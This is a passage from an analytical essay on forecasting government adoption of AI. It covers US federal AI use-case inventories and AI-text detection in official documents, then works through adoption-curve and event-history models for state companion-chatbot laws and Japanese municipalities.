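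Many of the listed systems were not yet in use. The inventory classifies each one as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818, about half of the total. Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of cases with a known stage were in pilot or pre-deployment, and about 9 per cent of all cases had been retired, which leaves roughly a third in full operation.

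The lists also often contain errors. In 2023 the GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that fifteen agencies correct their lists. Some agencies still don't give their use cases permanent identifiers, and Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 use cases between the 2024 and 2025 lists, about half of those listed in 2024. Forecasters can't follow the unmatched use cases from pilot to retirement.

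The 2025 form has a field for the date when a use case became operational or its pilot began, which partly gets around the changing rules. Where agencies filled it in, a forecaster can count systems by start date instead of the year they were first listed. That would show how many of NASA's 425 were already running in 2024. The resulting curve would still rise too steeply, because agencies may drop a retired system after listing it as retired for one year, so many short-lived early systems are missing.

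### Looking for AI in government documents

Researchers can also estimate AI use from public documents, without the government's cooperation. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates what fraction of a text is AI-generated. Documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, served as a baseline, and the rest dated from 2024 to 25 April 2026.

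The 2021 scores were close to zero everywhere, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI-assisted writing. The average fraction was 13 per cent at China's internet regulator, 11 per cent at its science ministry and 10 per cent in *Military Review*, a US Army journal. The average across sources was 7 per cent for China (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 12) and 5 per cent for the United States (1 to 11). These intervals overlap so much that the results don't establish which country's officials use AI more.

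A score of 5 per cent doesn't mean that 5 per cent of officials use AI, because the average is the same whether a chatbot wrote one whole document in twenty or one sentence in twenty across all of them. The method also misses emails, summaries and code, which aren't published. *Military Review* mostly publishes essays by officers and defence researchers, so its score reflects those writers' habits rather than a decision by the Army. But the score does give some view of the military, which the federal inventory leaves out.

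Detector error could make the results too high or too low. Paraphrasing can hide AI text, and Pangram has had few independent tests in Chinese. The baseline makes many false alarms unlikely, though it can't rule them out for newer styles of writing. Pangram's maker also helped fund the study. Some samples are very small, such as the five White House science office releases from 2026, in which the detector found no AI text.

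Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest repeating the test each month on a fixed set of sources, which would produce a series suitable for forecasting. Anyone who does this should rerun the new version on the old documents whenever the detector changes, or improved detection will look like a rise in AI use.

### Public services and dependence

There is much less evidence on whether AI has entered public services. The uses reported in surveys are mainly office work. More than 70 per cent of generative AI users in Esnaashari and colleagues' sample used it to write emails, while direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. Local governments in Japan most often named drafting speeches and greetings (1,292 cases), compared with 848 for drafting replies to residents.

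Inventories are more useful here because some entries include a purpose. Brookings found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's use cases (52 per cent) supported benefits processing and service delivery. A forecaster could count an agency's first deployed system of this kind as the adoption. However, FedScoop notes that agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of cases.

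None of these sources measures dependence. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, whose remark is a warning sign but not a measurement. A Japanese city of about 58,000 people came closer to measuring dependence when it reported using generative AI to draft answers or prepare material for up to 96 per cent of more than 150 questions from its assembly. Officials there could presumably go back to writing the answers themselves by working late more often, whereas dependence would mean that they no longer had the staff to do so. Forecasting dependence would first require records of what happens to a service when its AI system is unavailable.

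### Forecasting use that has no start date

AI use can spread without a formal decision. Chatbots are cheap or free and require little training, and staff can open them in a browser without going through procurement. Suppliers also add AI to software that offices already have, as seems to have happened in Yamagata. Even organisation-wide use may leave little trace in purchasing records. Japanese local governments reported 741 cases of using a generative AI service on the supplier's standard terms and 616 under individual contracts or other arrangements.

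The event history models described earlier assume that each jurisdiction adopts on one date and then leaves the risk set. Staff use of AI doesn't fit either part of this assumption. In a city with 5,000 employees, 3,000 may start using AI on different dates, and some of them will later stop.

One solution is to set a threshold for the share of staff using AI and treat the date when use crosses it as the adoption date. A straight line between Gallup's figures suggests that American public employees crossed a 25 per cent threshold in early 2024 and a 40 per cent threshold in about the third quarter of 2025. When use grows by ten points a year, a three-point survey error moves the date by almost four months, so the forecast should allow for that.

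Thresholds are harder to apply to individual states. A survey of 2,000 people has about forty respondents per state, so each state's estimate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Licence counts may work better for single agencies. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a spreadsheet of estimated licence numbers, which a forecaster could divide by the number of staff to get the share with access to AI. That share may be well above the share who use it.

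For a whole country, it is simpler to forecast the share of staff who use AI, without setting an adoption date. Gallup's series is the best basis for this in the United States. The British rise from 22 to 55 per cent is a weaker basis because it comes from only two surveys, and the researchers grouped professions differently in each.

An event history model still works if the forecast covers only the formal decision. The event might be the first organisation-wide approval of a generative AI tool, which is close to the Japanese ministry's definition. The forecast then doesn't cover unofficial use, and the forecaster should state this plainly, because a reader could easily take "46 per cent of municipalities" to mean that staff in the other 54 per cent don't use AI. About 935 of Japan's smaller municipalities had not adopted at the end of October 2025. If the hazard stayed between 24 and 26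 per cent a year, about 225 to 245 of them had adopted by the end of October 2026, and forecasters can check that number against the ministry's next survey.

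## Projecting the total with an adoption curve

An adoption curve is a formula for the running total of adopters. It estimates how many governments will have adopted by a given date, but not which ones. Forecasters mostly use the logistic curve or the Bass model. Both require an assumed ceiling on the number of adopters, and for companion chatbot laws the ceiling matters more than the choice of formula. Starting from the twelve states that had a law in early December 2026, a logistic curve projects 26 by the end of 2027 if the ceiling is 30 and 35 if it is 50.

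### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The logistic curve is:

N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N(t) is the number of adopters at time t, M is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the date when half of the eventual adopters have adopted. The arithmetic is easier with the odds N/(M − N), the ratio of adopters so far to eventual adopters still to come. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 50, the odds for chatbot laws rose from 2/48 in 2025 to 12/38 in 2026, a factor of 7.6. Another year at that rate would bring the odds to 2.4, or about 35 states.

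Gray's contact model, in which new adoptions depend on pairings between states with a law and states without one, is a yearly version of this curve. It has an obvious gap, because with no adopters there are no pairings and nobody ever goes first. The marketing scholar Frank Bass filled the gap in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested his model on sales of eleven household products. In yearly form it is:

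New adopters = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is now the number of adopters at the start of the year. The first bracket is the hazard for eventual adopters that have not yet adopted, and the second is the number of them. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, describes p as the coefficient of innovation, or external influence, and q as the coefficient of imitation. For customers, q represents word of mouth. For a government, p is the chance that it would adopt in a given year if nobody else had, perhaps because of a local scandal or an offer of federal money. The term qN/M is the extra chance from other governments' adoptions, and it grows as they accumulate. M leaves out governments that will never adopt, so the hazard in the formula is higher than a hazard calculated over the whole risk set.

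If q is zero, the hazard is constant and the total rises fastest at the start. Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, spread roughly like this. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) reports that federal funds became available in January 1966, to every state at once, and that 26 states joined within a year and 37 within two. The first-year figure makes p about 0.52. In the second year, 11 of the remaining 24 states joined, a hazard of 0.46, so the hazard did not rise as it would with a positive q.

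### What two years of chatbot laws can support

The table of chatbot laws in the section on defining adoption has two adopters in 2025 and ten in 2026. Brennen's wider count, which includes "similar" laws, has fourteen in 2026 and so a total of sixteen. The two counts give these totals for the end of 2027:

| Method | From 12 states | From 16 states |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 21 | 27 |
| Logistic, ceiling 30 | 26 | 28 |
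| Logistic, ceiling 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Yearly Bass model, ceiling 50 | Impossible | Impossible |

The constant-hazard row uses the 2026 hazard for 2027. At 23 per cent, between eight and nine of the 38 states at risk in 2027 would adopt that year. On Brennen's count, the hazard is 32 per cent and 34 states remain at risk.

The yearly Bass model fails here because it predicts more new adopters in 2027 than there are states left. No state had adopted before 2025, so the equation for 2025 is 2 = 50p, and p is 0.04. For 2026 it is 10 = (0.04 + 2q/50) × 48, which makes q about 4.2. The hazard for 2027 is then 0.04 + 4.2 × 12/50, or 1.05, which gives about 40 new adopters from the 38 remaining states. On Brennen's count, q is 6.3 and the hazard is just over 2. For comparison, Lilien and colleagues use a q of 0.41 in their worked example, a room temperature control unit.

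The problem comes partly from the yearly step, because the formula fixes the hazard at the start of each year. This does little harm when adoption is slow. A continuous version, in which the hazard changes from day to day, can never pass the ceiling. Fitted to the same totals of two and twelve, it gives 34 states with a ceiling of 50 and 25 with a ceiling of 30, almost the same as the logistic curve.

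The continuous version adds no information either. Both models have three unknowns, but the forecaster has only two totals. For any ceiling above twelve, one logistic curve passes exactly through both points, so a perfect fit is no evidence for any particular ceiling. Lilien and colleagues call for at least four observations, and even then they recommend setting M from outside evidence. The chatbot laws will not have four year-end totals until the end of 2028. Until then, the forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. For example, it rises from 35 to 37 if Michigan's bill becomes law before the end of December.

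The size of the jump is also a reason to doubt that states were mainly copying one another, because a common shock, an event that affects many governments at once, can produce the same jump. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children. Character.AI, which lets users create and talk to AI characters, settled several of them in January 2026. One of the families lives in Colorado, where the mother of a girl who died by suicide at 13 approached lawmakers about a bill. Colorado's governor signed one that year. Every state also received the same signal from the federal government. Brennen points out that President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws listed child safety among the subjects that the federal government should not preempt.

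There is also evidence of copying. NPR reports that the bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington were largely modelled on California's SB 243. But copying the text does not necessarily mean that California's example prompted these states to act. Their lawmakers may have been alarmed by the lawsuits and used the most readily available draft.

In the Bass model, copying enters through q and a common shock through p. Two totals aren't enough to tell them apart. If the whole jump was a shock, p rose from 0.04 to about 0.23 in 2026, and the forecast for 2027 depends on how long the shock lasts. If p stays at 0.23, the total reaches 21 that year. If it falls back to 0.04, only one or two more states adopt. A fall that steep looks unlikely, since Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

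The forecast of 35 looks too high for a different reason. It requires 23 new adopters in 2027, close to the 26 that Medicaid gained in its first year, but the federal government was then paying between 50 and 83 per cent of Medicaid's cost, and no one is paying states to pass chatbot laws.

### Choosing the ceiling from past policies

State lotteries show that the early part of an adoption curve can reveal little about its ceiling. New Hampshire had the first lottery in 1964. Mallinson and Jansa report 27 states with lotteries by 1986, the last year in Berry and Berry's study, and 44 by 2013. In 1986, a forecaster could have fitted a logistic curve exactly to the 1964 and 1986 counts with any ceiling from 28 to 50. A ceiling of 30 gives 30 states in 2013, which is 14 too low. A ceiling of 50 gives almost 50, which is about six too high.

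The Health Care Compact stalled at nine member states, not the four that Mallinson and Jansa give. It launched less than a year after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, and Georgia joined first, in April 2011. ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported in May 2014 that Kansas had become the ninth member, and Ballotpedia's *Health Care Compact*, with references checked in March 2016, still lists nine. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50, drawn through one member in 2011 and nine in 2014, gives about 26 by spring 2016.

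The compact's politics would have been a better guide to its final total than its early growth was. It appealed to conservatives who wanted a way around the Affordable Care Act, so most Democratic-controlled states were never likely to join. Companion chatbot laws have wider appeal. Twelve states have one, eight controlled by Democrats and four by Republicans, so a ceiling of nine or ten is impossible and one in the low teens is improbable.

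Two cases are too few to set a ceiling, and the choice of cases can easily bias it. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) cite a review of research on 23 state policies, which averaged just over 29 adopters. Researchers tend to pick policies that spread, so Karch and colleagues looked at all 43 national interstate compacts, formal agreements open to every state. Twenty had ten members or fewer, and eight had 41 or more. Lilien and colleagues warn of the same bias in product forecasts, because most surviving sales histories are of successful products.

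The forecaster should compare like with like, though. Chatbot laws have already passed ten states, so the twenty compacts that never did are no longer relevant. That leaves 23:

| Final membership | Compacts | Share of the 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 11–19 | 4 | 17% |
| 20–40 | 11 | 48% |
| 41–50 | 8 | 35% |

The logistic curve gives 15, 26 and 33 states at the end of 2027 for ceilings of 15, 30 and 45 respectively, which represent the three groups. The average, weighted by the shares in the table, is about 27. Compacts are an imperfect comparison because a state usually joins one by passing a text that other states have already agreed on, while a legislature can amend a chatbot bill to suit itself. The compact shares therefore probably make the forecast slightly too low.

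A ceiling of 50 states is a poor default even for popular policies. Mallinson and Jansa selected 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted, and only 18 of those reached all 50. A fast start also doesn't imply a high ceiling. DellaVigna and Kim studied 602 state policies and found that adoption has sped up since 2000, but mostly among laws with up to 20 adopters. Laws with more than 20 adopters are more likely to be bipartisan.

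Current bills also help estimate the total. The August edition of Gluck and Fryc's tracker shows eight states outside the twelve where at least one chamber had passed some kind of chatbot bill: Arizona, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Utah. Adding these to the twelve gives 20. At the high end, lawmakers introduced chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Adding the four states whose legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*, gives 41. Most introduced bills fail, and states without one in 2026 may produce one later, so neither 20 nor 41 is a firm limit. A central value of 30 with a range from 20 to 41 is reasonable and agrees fairly well with the compacts.

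The ceiling can also change. Mallinson and Jansa note that right-to-work laws, which limit unions' power to collect fees from workers, stalled and then began to spread again. A forecaster who sets a ceiling for chatbot laws in 2026 should revise it if party control changes in several states or a new kind of harm becomes known.

### A curve for AI use in Japan's municipalities

The Japanese survey in the previous section is a better test of these methods because it has three counts and covers every local government. Of the 1,721 municipalities outside the twenty largest cities, about 130 had adopted a generative AI tool by the end of 2023, 514 by the end of 2024 and about 786 by the end of October 2025.

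The first two counts are much like those for the chatbot laws. If no municipality had adopted by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, the hazard was about 8 per cent in 2023 and 24 per cent in 2024. A yearly Bass model fitted to those two years, assuming that every municipality eventually adopts, has a q of about 2 and gives a hazard of about 70 per cent for 2025. The actual hazard was equivalent to 26 per cent a year. The logistic curve through the counts for 2023 and 2024 also overshot, giving about 1,075 adopters in October 2025, nearly 300 too many.

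A forecaster who had kept the 2024 hazard constant would have come close. This is only one case, and a municipality choosing software differs from a state passing a law, but it is a reason to give the constant-hazard figure of 21 states more weight than the larger totals in the chatbot table.

With a third count, the forecaster can estimate all three numbers in the logistic curve, including the ceiling, which comes out at about 890 municipalities, or 52 per cent. Only about a hundred of the 935 remaining municipalities would then ever adopt, even though some 270 had adopted in the previous ten months. A ceiling near half is also hard to believe because all 47 prefectures and all twenty of the largest cities have already adopted. The estimate is low because a logistic curve can fit a hazard that stopped rising only by lowering the ceiling.

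The three approaches differ widely on the total for the end of October 2026:

| Method | Municipalities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling estimated at 890 | 875 | 51% |
| Constant hazard of 24–26% | 1,010–1,030 | 59–60% |
| Logistic through the last two counts, ceiling 1,721 | 1,130 | 66% |

The middle forecast is the most plausible, since the hazard barely changed between 2024 and 2025.

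### Counts of systems have no natural ceiling

The Japanese series has an upper limit because it measures a share of organisations. At most 1,721 municipalities can adopt, and the true ceiling may be lower if some never do. A count of AI systems has no such limit, because an agency can keep adding systems or start listing one system as three.

Fitting a logistic curve to the US federal inventory of AI use cases gives an unreliable ceiling. The inventory lists 710 use cases for 2023 and 3,611 for 2025. The 2024 total was first published as 1,757 and later revised to about 2,130. The estimated ceiling is about 8,300 with the first total and about 4,400 with the revised one. Revising one year's count nearly halves the estimate, and there is no reason to believe either ceiling. For a count like this, it is better to forecast growth a year or two ahead and leave the ceiling out.

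Counts of laws have the same problem. States passed 159 AI laws in 2025 and could pass 300 in some later year, but no more than fifty states can have an AI law. The two measures can also change at different rates. Brennen's figures for 1 July show 10 per cent fewer AI laws in 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of states that had passed one fell by 26 per cent, from 39 to 29. The states that passed any averaged 3.8 laws each, up from 3.1.

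### When a curve is enough

A curve is enough when the forecaster needs only a total, has at least four counts made under the same definition, and has outside evidence for the ceiling. A large number of governments also helps, because their individual choices then tend to average out. A supplier estimating how many Japanese municipalities will have a generative AI tool in two years could reasonably use a curve, or just a constant hazard, without knowing anything about particular towns.

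The chatbot laws meet few of these conditions. A company that runs a companion chatbot also needs to know which states will act, since a law in Texas covers many more users than one in Wyoming, though each adds one to the total. The Bass model also assumes that all eventual adopters have the same hazard and influence each other equally. It would therefore give Texas, which had no regular session in 2026, the same chance of adopting a law in 2027 as Michigan, where one chamber has already passed a bill. The forecaster needs a model of individual jurisdictions to tell these states apart.

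Such a model also has trouble with small numbers. Mallinson and Jansa repeatedly estimated the effect of neighbouring states' adoptions as each policy spread, and the estimates changed substantially until about twenty states had adopted. With twelve adopters, a model built only on chatbot laws would be unreliable, so the forecaster also has to use data on earlier policies. The curve is still useful for checking the result. If the probabilities for the 38 remaining states add up to thirty adoptions in 2027, that is more than Medicaid had in its first year, and the forecaster should look for a mistake.

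## Estimating each jurisdiction's chance of adopting

An event history model gives every state its own hazard, so Michigan and Texas can get different forecasts for 2027. The model is a regression on a yes-or-no outcome, and standard software can fit it in seconds. Most of the forecaster's work is arranging the data and deciding what to assume about future years.

### One row per state and year

The dataset has one row for each state in each year it could adopt. The outcome column is 0 until the state adopts and 1 in the year it does. The state then leaves the risk set and has no more rows. Mallinson and Jansa note that such datasets usually start in the year of the first adoption, which is 2025 for companion chatbot laws. Here are the rows for four states.

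| State | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2025 | 1 |
| Washington | 2025 | 0 |
| Washington | 2026 | 1 |
| Michigan | 2025 | 0 |
| Michigan | 2026 | 0 |
| Texas | 2025 | 0 |

Texas has no row for 2026 but has one for 2027. The fifty states have 50 rows for 2025 and 44 for 2026, and the outcome is 1 in twelve of these 94 rows. Other columns hold the predictors, such as party control or the share of a state's peers that have adopted. A predictor based on other states normally takes its value from the end of the previous year, so that the model can't use a law signed in June to explain one signed in April.

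Michigan's record is right-censored, meaning that its two rows show only that the state went two years without adopting. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) warn in *Survival prediction models*, a tutorial on the same method in medicine, that leaving out censored cases can bias predictions. If the chatbot dataset included only the twelve adopters, two would adopt in 2025 and all ten of the others in 2026, so the estimated hazard for 2026 would be 100 per cent instead of 23.

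A forecaster who fits the model in the middle of a year also has to decide how to treat that year's unfinished rows. Suresh and colleagues describe three rules for a patient who drops out partway through a period: count the period, count it only if the patient lasted at least half of it, or leave it out. For state laws, a better rule is to treat the year as finished once the legislature has adjourned until January. Michigan's 2026 row, for example, is provisional until the end of December.

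### From predictors to a hazard

A hazard must lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted sum of predictors can take any value. The logit model gets around this by making the sum equal to the logarithm of the odds:

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here h is the hazard for one state in one year, the x's are the predictors and the β's are their coefficients. The baseline for year t, αₜ, is the log odds for a state whose predictors are all zero. If S is the right-hand side, the hazard is 1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

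The software chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. That probability, the likelihood, is a product over all the rows:

L = ∏ h^y (1 − h)^(1 − y)

The outcome y is 0 or 1, so a row contributes h if the state adopted and 1 − h if it did not. Washington contributes (1 − h₂₀₂₅) × h₂₀₂₆, and Michigan contributes (1 − h₂₀₂₅) × (1 − h₂₀₂₆). A state's years are not independent of each other, but we can still multiply its rows because each hazard is the probability of adopting given that the state has not adopted before. The product is therefore the probability of the state's whole history.

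The chatbot data can illustrate this without any predictors. If the hazard is the same in both years, the likelihood is highest at 12/94, or about 13 per cent. If each year has its own hazard, the likelihood is highest at 4 and 23 per cent, and the observed outcomes are about fifty times as probable as under a single hazard. This is strong evidence that the hazard rose in 2026, though it does not explain why.

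Predictors then make the estimated chance of adopting differ between states. In an invented example, the baseline is −3.0 in every year, the coefficient on the share of peers that have adopted is 1.5, and a full-time legislature (one whose members work most of the year) adds 0.8.

| Legislature | Peers that have adopted | Log odds | Hazard per year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
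| Full-time | 40% | −1.60 | 0.168 | 42% |
| Part-time | 10% | −2.85 | 0.055 | 15.5% |

For the full-time legislature, the sum is −3.0 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = −1.6. The odds are e^(−1.6), or 0.202, and the hazard is 0.202/1.202, or 0.168. The chance of adopting within three years is one minus the chance of not adopting in any of the three years, or 1 − 0.832³ = 0.42. Tripling the hazard would give 0.50, which is too high because a state that adopts in the first year cannot adopt again in the second.

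The 42 per cent estimate also assumes that no more peers adopt. If the share of peers that have adopted rises from 40 per cent to 50 per cent in the second year and 60 per cent in the third, the hazards for those years are 0.190 and 0.214, and the three-year chance is 47 per cent.

Coefficients are easy to misread. A coefficient of 0.8 always multiplies the odds by 2.2, but its effect on the hazard depends on the state's starting hazard. When 40 per cent of a state's peers have adopted, a full-time legislature raises the hazard from 8 to 17 per cent. In a state whose hazard is 0.7 per cent, the same coefficient adds less than one percentage point.

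### The baseline in years that have not happened yet

The baseline αₜ absorbs whatever affects every state at once, such as a wave of lawsuits or a presidential order. The most flexible choice is a separate baseline for each year, but *Back to the Future* (Carter and Signorino, 2010) shows that this can fail. If no state adopts in some year, lowering that year's baseline always improves the fit, so no finite estimate exists. Statisticians call this separation, and many programs respond by dropping the year. In the paper's simulations of hazards that fell over time, an average of about 45 per cent of the yearly terms had to be dropped.

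They recommend replacing the yearly terms with t, t² and t³, where t is the number of years since the start. With these three terms, the estimated hazard can rise, fall, or do both over time. In the simulations, this method always beat separate yearly terms and generally did as well as splines, which are smooth curves made by joining several pieces.

Carter and Signorino also reviewed 119 articles that included such time terms and found only seven that plotted or interpreted the hazard. Most researchers wanted to know about the predictors and treated time as a nuisance. Forecasters can't treat it that way, because the baseline sets the level of the hazard for every state, and the fitted model has no baseline value for future years. The two chatbot baselines, from the model without predictors, are −3.18 for 2025 and −1.22 for 2026. Keeping the 2026 value reproduces the constant-hazard forecast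 of eight or nine new adopters in 2027. Extending a straight line through the two values to 2027 gives a baseline of 0.73, a hazard of 67 per cent and about 26 new adopters.

Two years of data are too few to fit a cubic, which has four unknowns. Even with ten years, extending a cubic is risky because t³ soon dominates the other terms. It is usually safer to hold the latest baseline constant, or average the last few, and then vary it across simulations. The Japanese municipalities' hazard stayed near 25 per cent when the curves predicted a surge, which is a small piece of evidence for this approach.

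Rows from the same state share traits that the predictors miss, so 94 rows hold less information than 94 unrelated cases, and uncertainty estimates should account for this. Buckley and Westerland (2004), in *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors*, complained that diffusion researchers largely ignored this problem, along with the choice of time terms and equation.

### Cox models

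The Cox model is the main alternative to the logit. Its hazard is h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx), and the forecaster does not have to specify the baseline h₀(t). At each signing, the model compares the state that adopted with all those still at risk, so only the order of adoptions matters. This suits data with exact dates. Jones and Branton (2005) argued in *Beyond Logit and Probit* that it is often the better choice for state policy adoption for this reason. They also extended it to competing events, so a forecaster can estimate separate hazards when a state might pass either a ban on companion chatbots for minors or a disclosure law. In the simulations in *Getting Time Right* (Metzger and Jones 2022), Cox models did as well as logit models on simple panels of yes-or-no outcomes and considerably better on complex ones.

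The Cox model's unspecified baseline is a drawback for forecasting. Software must estimate the baseline in a second step before it can produce any probability, and that estimate ends where the data end. A forecaster can use the model to estimate that Oregon's hazard is twice Ohio's, but must still supply the baseline for 2027. The model also assumes that no two events happen at the same moment, but in yearly data ten states share the year 2026. Approximations can handle such ties, but Suresh and colleagues suggest using a discrete-time model when there are many.

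The yearly logit and the Cox model are similar. Carter and Signorino explain that replacing the logit with the related complementary log-log formula gives the yearly version of a Cox model, and that the logit comes very close to it when hazards are low. Suresh and colleagues tested discrete-time and Cox models on public medical datasets. Some discrete-time models predicted better than Cox, but the ranking of methods changed across datasets. A Cox model is a good choice for a researcher who has exact signing dates and wants to know which factors matter. For yearly probabilities, the logit is simpler, and its assumptions about the future are easier to see.

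### Models for states that legislate repeatedly

A model of first adoptions drops each state from the data after its first law, which wastes most of the evidence if the event is "any AI law". Twenty-nine states passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026. The simplest fix is to keep each state in the data after it adopts, but the model then treats California's tenth AI law as the same kind of event as another state's first.

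A state that has passed one law may pass another for two reasons. The first law may make the next one easier, because staff have learned the subject and a committee now handles it, so the state's hazard rises after the first law. Or the state may legislate more than others on everything, in which case its hazard was already higher before the first law. Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn (2002) set out duration models for repeated events, and later simulations in *Analyzing the Robustness of Semi-Parametric Duration Models* (2017) favoured the conditional frailty model. This version of the Cox model allows for both explanations by giving each event in the sequence its own baseline hazard and each state its own random term.

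Repeated-event models cannot correct a poor count of events. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* contrasts Colorado, which passed one wide-ranging act on high-risk AI systems, with California, which in 2024 took up many narrow laws on subjects such as election deepfakes and digital replicas of performers. A repeated-event model would score California as several times more active, although Colorado's single act may have placed more duties on companies. For companion chatbots, only New York and California have legislated more than once, so it still makes sense to forecast first adoptions.

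### Cure models for states that will never adopt

The logit model assumes that any state still at risk would adopt eventually if the hazard never fell to zero. Cure models drop this assumption. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse. The model estimates a probability π that a state will ever adopt, along with a hazard that applies only if it will:

chance of adopting within n years = π × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ)

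If the full-time legislature with a hazard of 0.168 has a 60 per cent chance of being an eventual adopter, its chance of adopting in the first year is 0.6 × 0.168, or 10 per cent. Five years without a law are evidence that it will never adopt one, so the chance that it will ever adopt falls to 37 per cent, and its chance of adopting in the sixth year falls to 6 per cent. A logit model with a constant baseline would still give 17 per cent for the sixth year.

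Adding up π, the chance that a state ever adopts, over all the states gives the ceiling of the adoption curve, so a cure model replaces one guess about the whole country with fifty state estimates. But early data can't distinguish a state that will never adopt from one that has not adopted yet. Mallinson and Jansa think these models are most useful once adoptions have truly plateaued, and they add that a state classed as "cured" may still adopt if its politics change.

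Until then the forecaster can set π by judgment. If 30 states eventually pass chatbot laws, 18 of the remaining 38 will adopt, an average π of 47 per cent. The ten adoptions in 2026 then came from only about 28 eventual adopters, a hazard of about 36 per cent. If that hazard continues, six or seven states will pass laws in 2027 instead of eight or nine.

### An event history study of state AI laws

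The main attempt to apply these methods to AI rules is by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. They took NCSL's list of AI bills for 2018 to 2022, which held 181 bills, 27 of them enacted. Their event was a state's first AI law of any kind. It could be a limit on facial recognition or a partnership between universities and business. States entered the data in 2017 and left after their first law, which gave 266 rows. A logit model with fifteen predictors produced these results, among others:

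| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year later | 2.94 | 19 | 5.8 to 61 |
| Inflation one point higher | −2.51 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Unemployment one point higher | −1.04 | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.96 |
| One more earlier AI bill in the state | 0.69 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Share of US economy one point larger | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.99 to 1.9 |
| Democrats control governorship and legislature | 2.19 | 8.9 | 0.8 to 100 |
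| A bordering state has adopted | 0.86 | 2.4 | 0.4 to 15 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors. The evidence for links with economic size and Democratic control is weak because their ranges include 1, the value for no effect. Income, education, legislators' average ideology and the Trump vote showed no clear link with adoption, nor did adoption by bordering or ideologically similar states.

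Parinandi and colleagues suggest that voters see AI as a threat to jobs, so lawmakers avoid the subject when the economy is bad. In a second model, which counted bills introduced instead of laws, activity was also lower when unemployment and inflation were high, while Democratic control made no difference in that model. Individual votes fit the explanation less well. Across 3,003 votes on AI bills, legislators were more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were high. The researchers think legislators may value AI bills in hard times but put off passing them until the economy improves.

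Party mattered more in those votes, but only on bills that protect consumers from AI. Democrats had an estimated 99.8 per cent chance of voting yes on such a bill, compared with 84 per cent for Republicans. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, the parties did not clearly differ.

### How much the study can bear

Fifteen predictors is a lot for so few adoptions. A rough rule in statistics is to have about ten events per predictor, and the 27 laws provide fewer than two. First adoptions were even rarer, because some states passed several laws. The bills whose votes the researchers analysed came from only twelve states. One more predictor, whether one party controlled both chambers, dropped out of the model because it predicted adoption perfectly, another case of the separation problem. Presumably no state with a split legislature adopted, but so few legislatures were split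 in those years that this means little.

The missing neighbour effect is also only weak evidence that states don't imitate their neighbours. The range in the table runs from less than half the odds to fifteen times the odds, so the data fit avoidance, no imitation or strong imitation. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said that diffusion might still be happening and that he expected more of its classic forms in the years ahead.

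The inflation result is the least convincing, even though it has one of the smallest margins of error relative to its size. The model uses a single national inflation figure for each year, so its 266 rows contain at most six different values. Anything else that changed nationally from year to year could produce the same coefficient. The model also includes a straight-line trend, and the two terms partly offset each other, with 1.2 points of extra inflation cancelling a whole year of growth. The count of laws may also be incomplete for 2022, when inflation was very high, because NCSL last updated the list on 26 August that year.

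Unemployment is better evidence because it differs between states. But it peaked everywhere in 2020, when the pandemic also cut short many legislative sessions, and the model has no separate term for that year. A forecaster could check either result by giving each year its own baseline. Inflation would then drop out of the model, and the unemployment coefficient would depend only on differences between states in the same year.

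### What its coefficients would get wrong now

Parinandi called the study "already dated" in the 2025 interview. Its data end before the release of ChatGPT, and most of the legislation has come since. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) counted nearly 900 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, and 142 of them passed.

The time trend is the first part of the model to fail, though the failure did not show until 2026. Extended for three more years at 2.94 a year, the trend would turn a 1 per cent chance in 2022 into a 99 per cent chance in 2025. That forecast would have looked good, since 46 states passed an AI law in 2025. Parinandi and colleagues also fitted a version that keeps states in the data after their first law. Its trend is 1.69 a year, which multiplies the odds by 5.4 each year. By 1 July 2025, 39 states had passed an AI law that year. With inflation and unemployment unchanged, the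 trend implies 47 or 48 by the same date in 2026, but the actual number was 29. The model has no term for the legislative calendar, so it does not account for legislatures that skip even years or meet only briefly in them.

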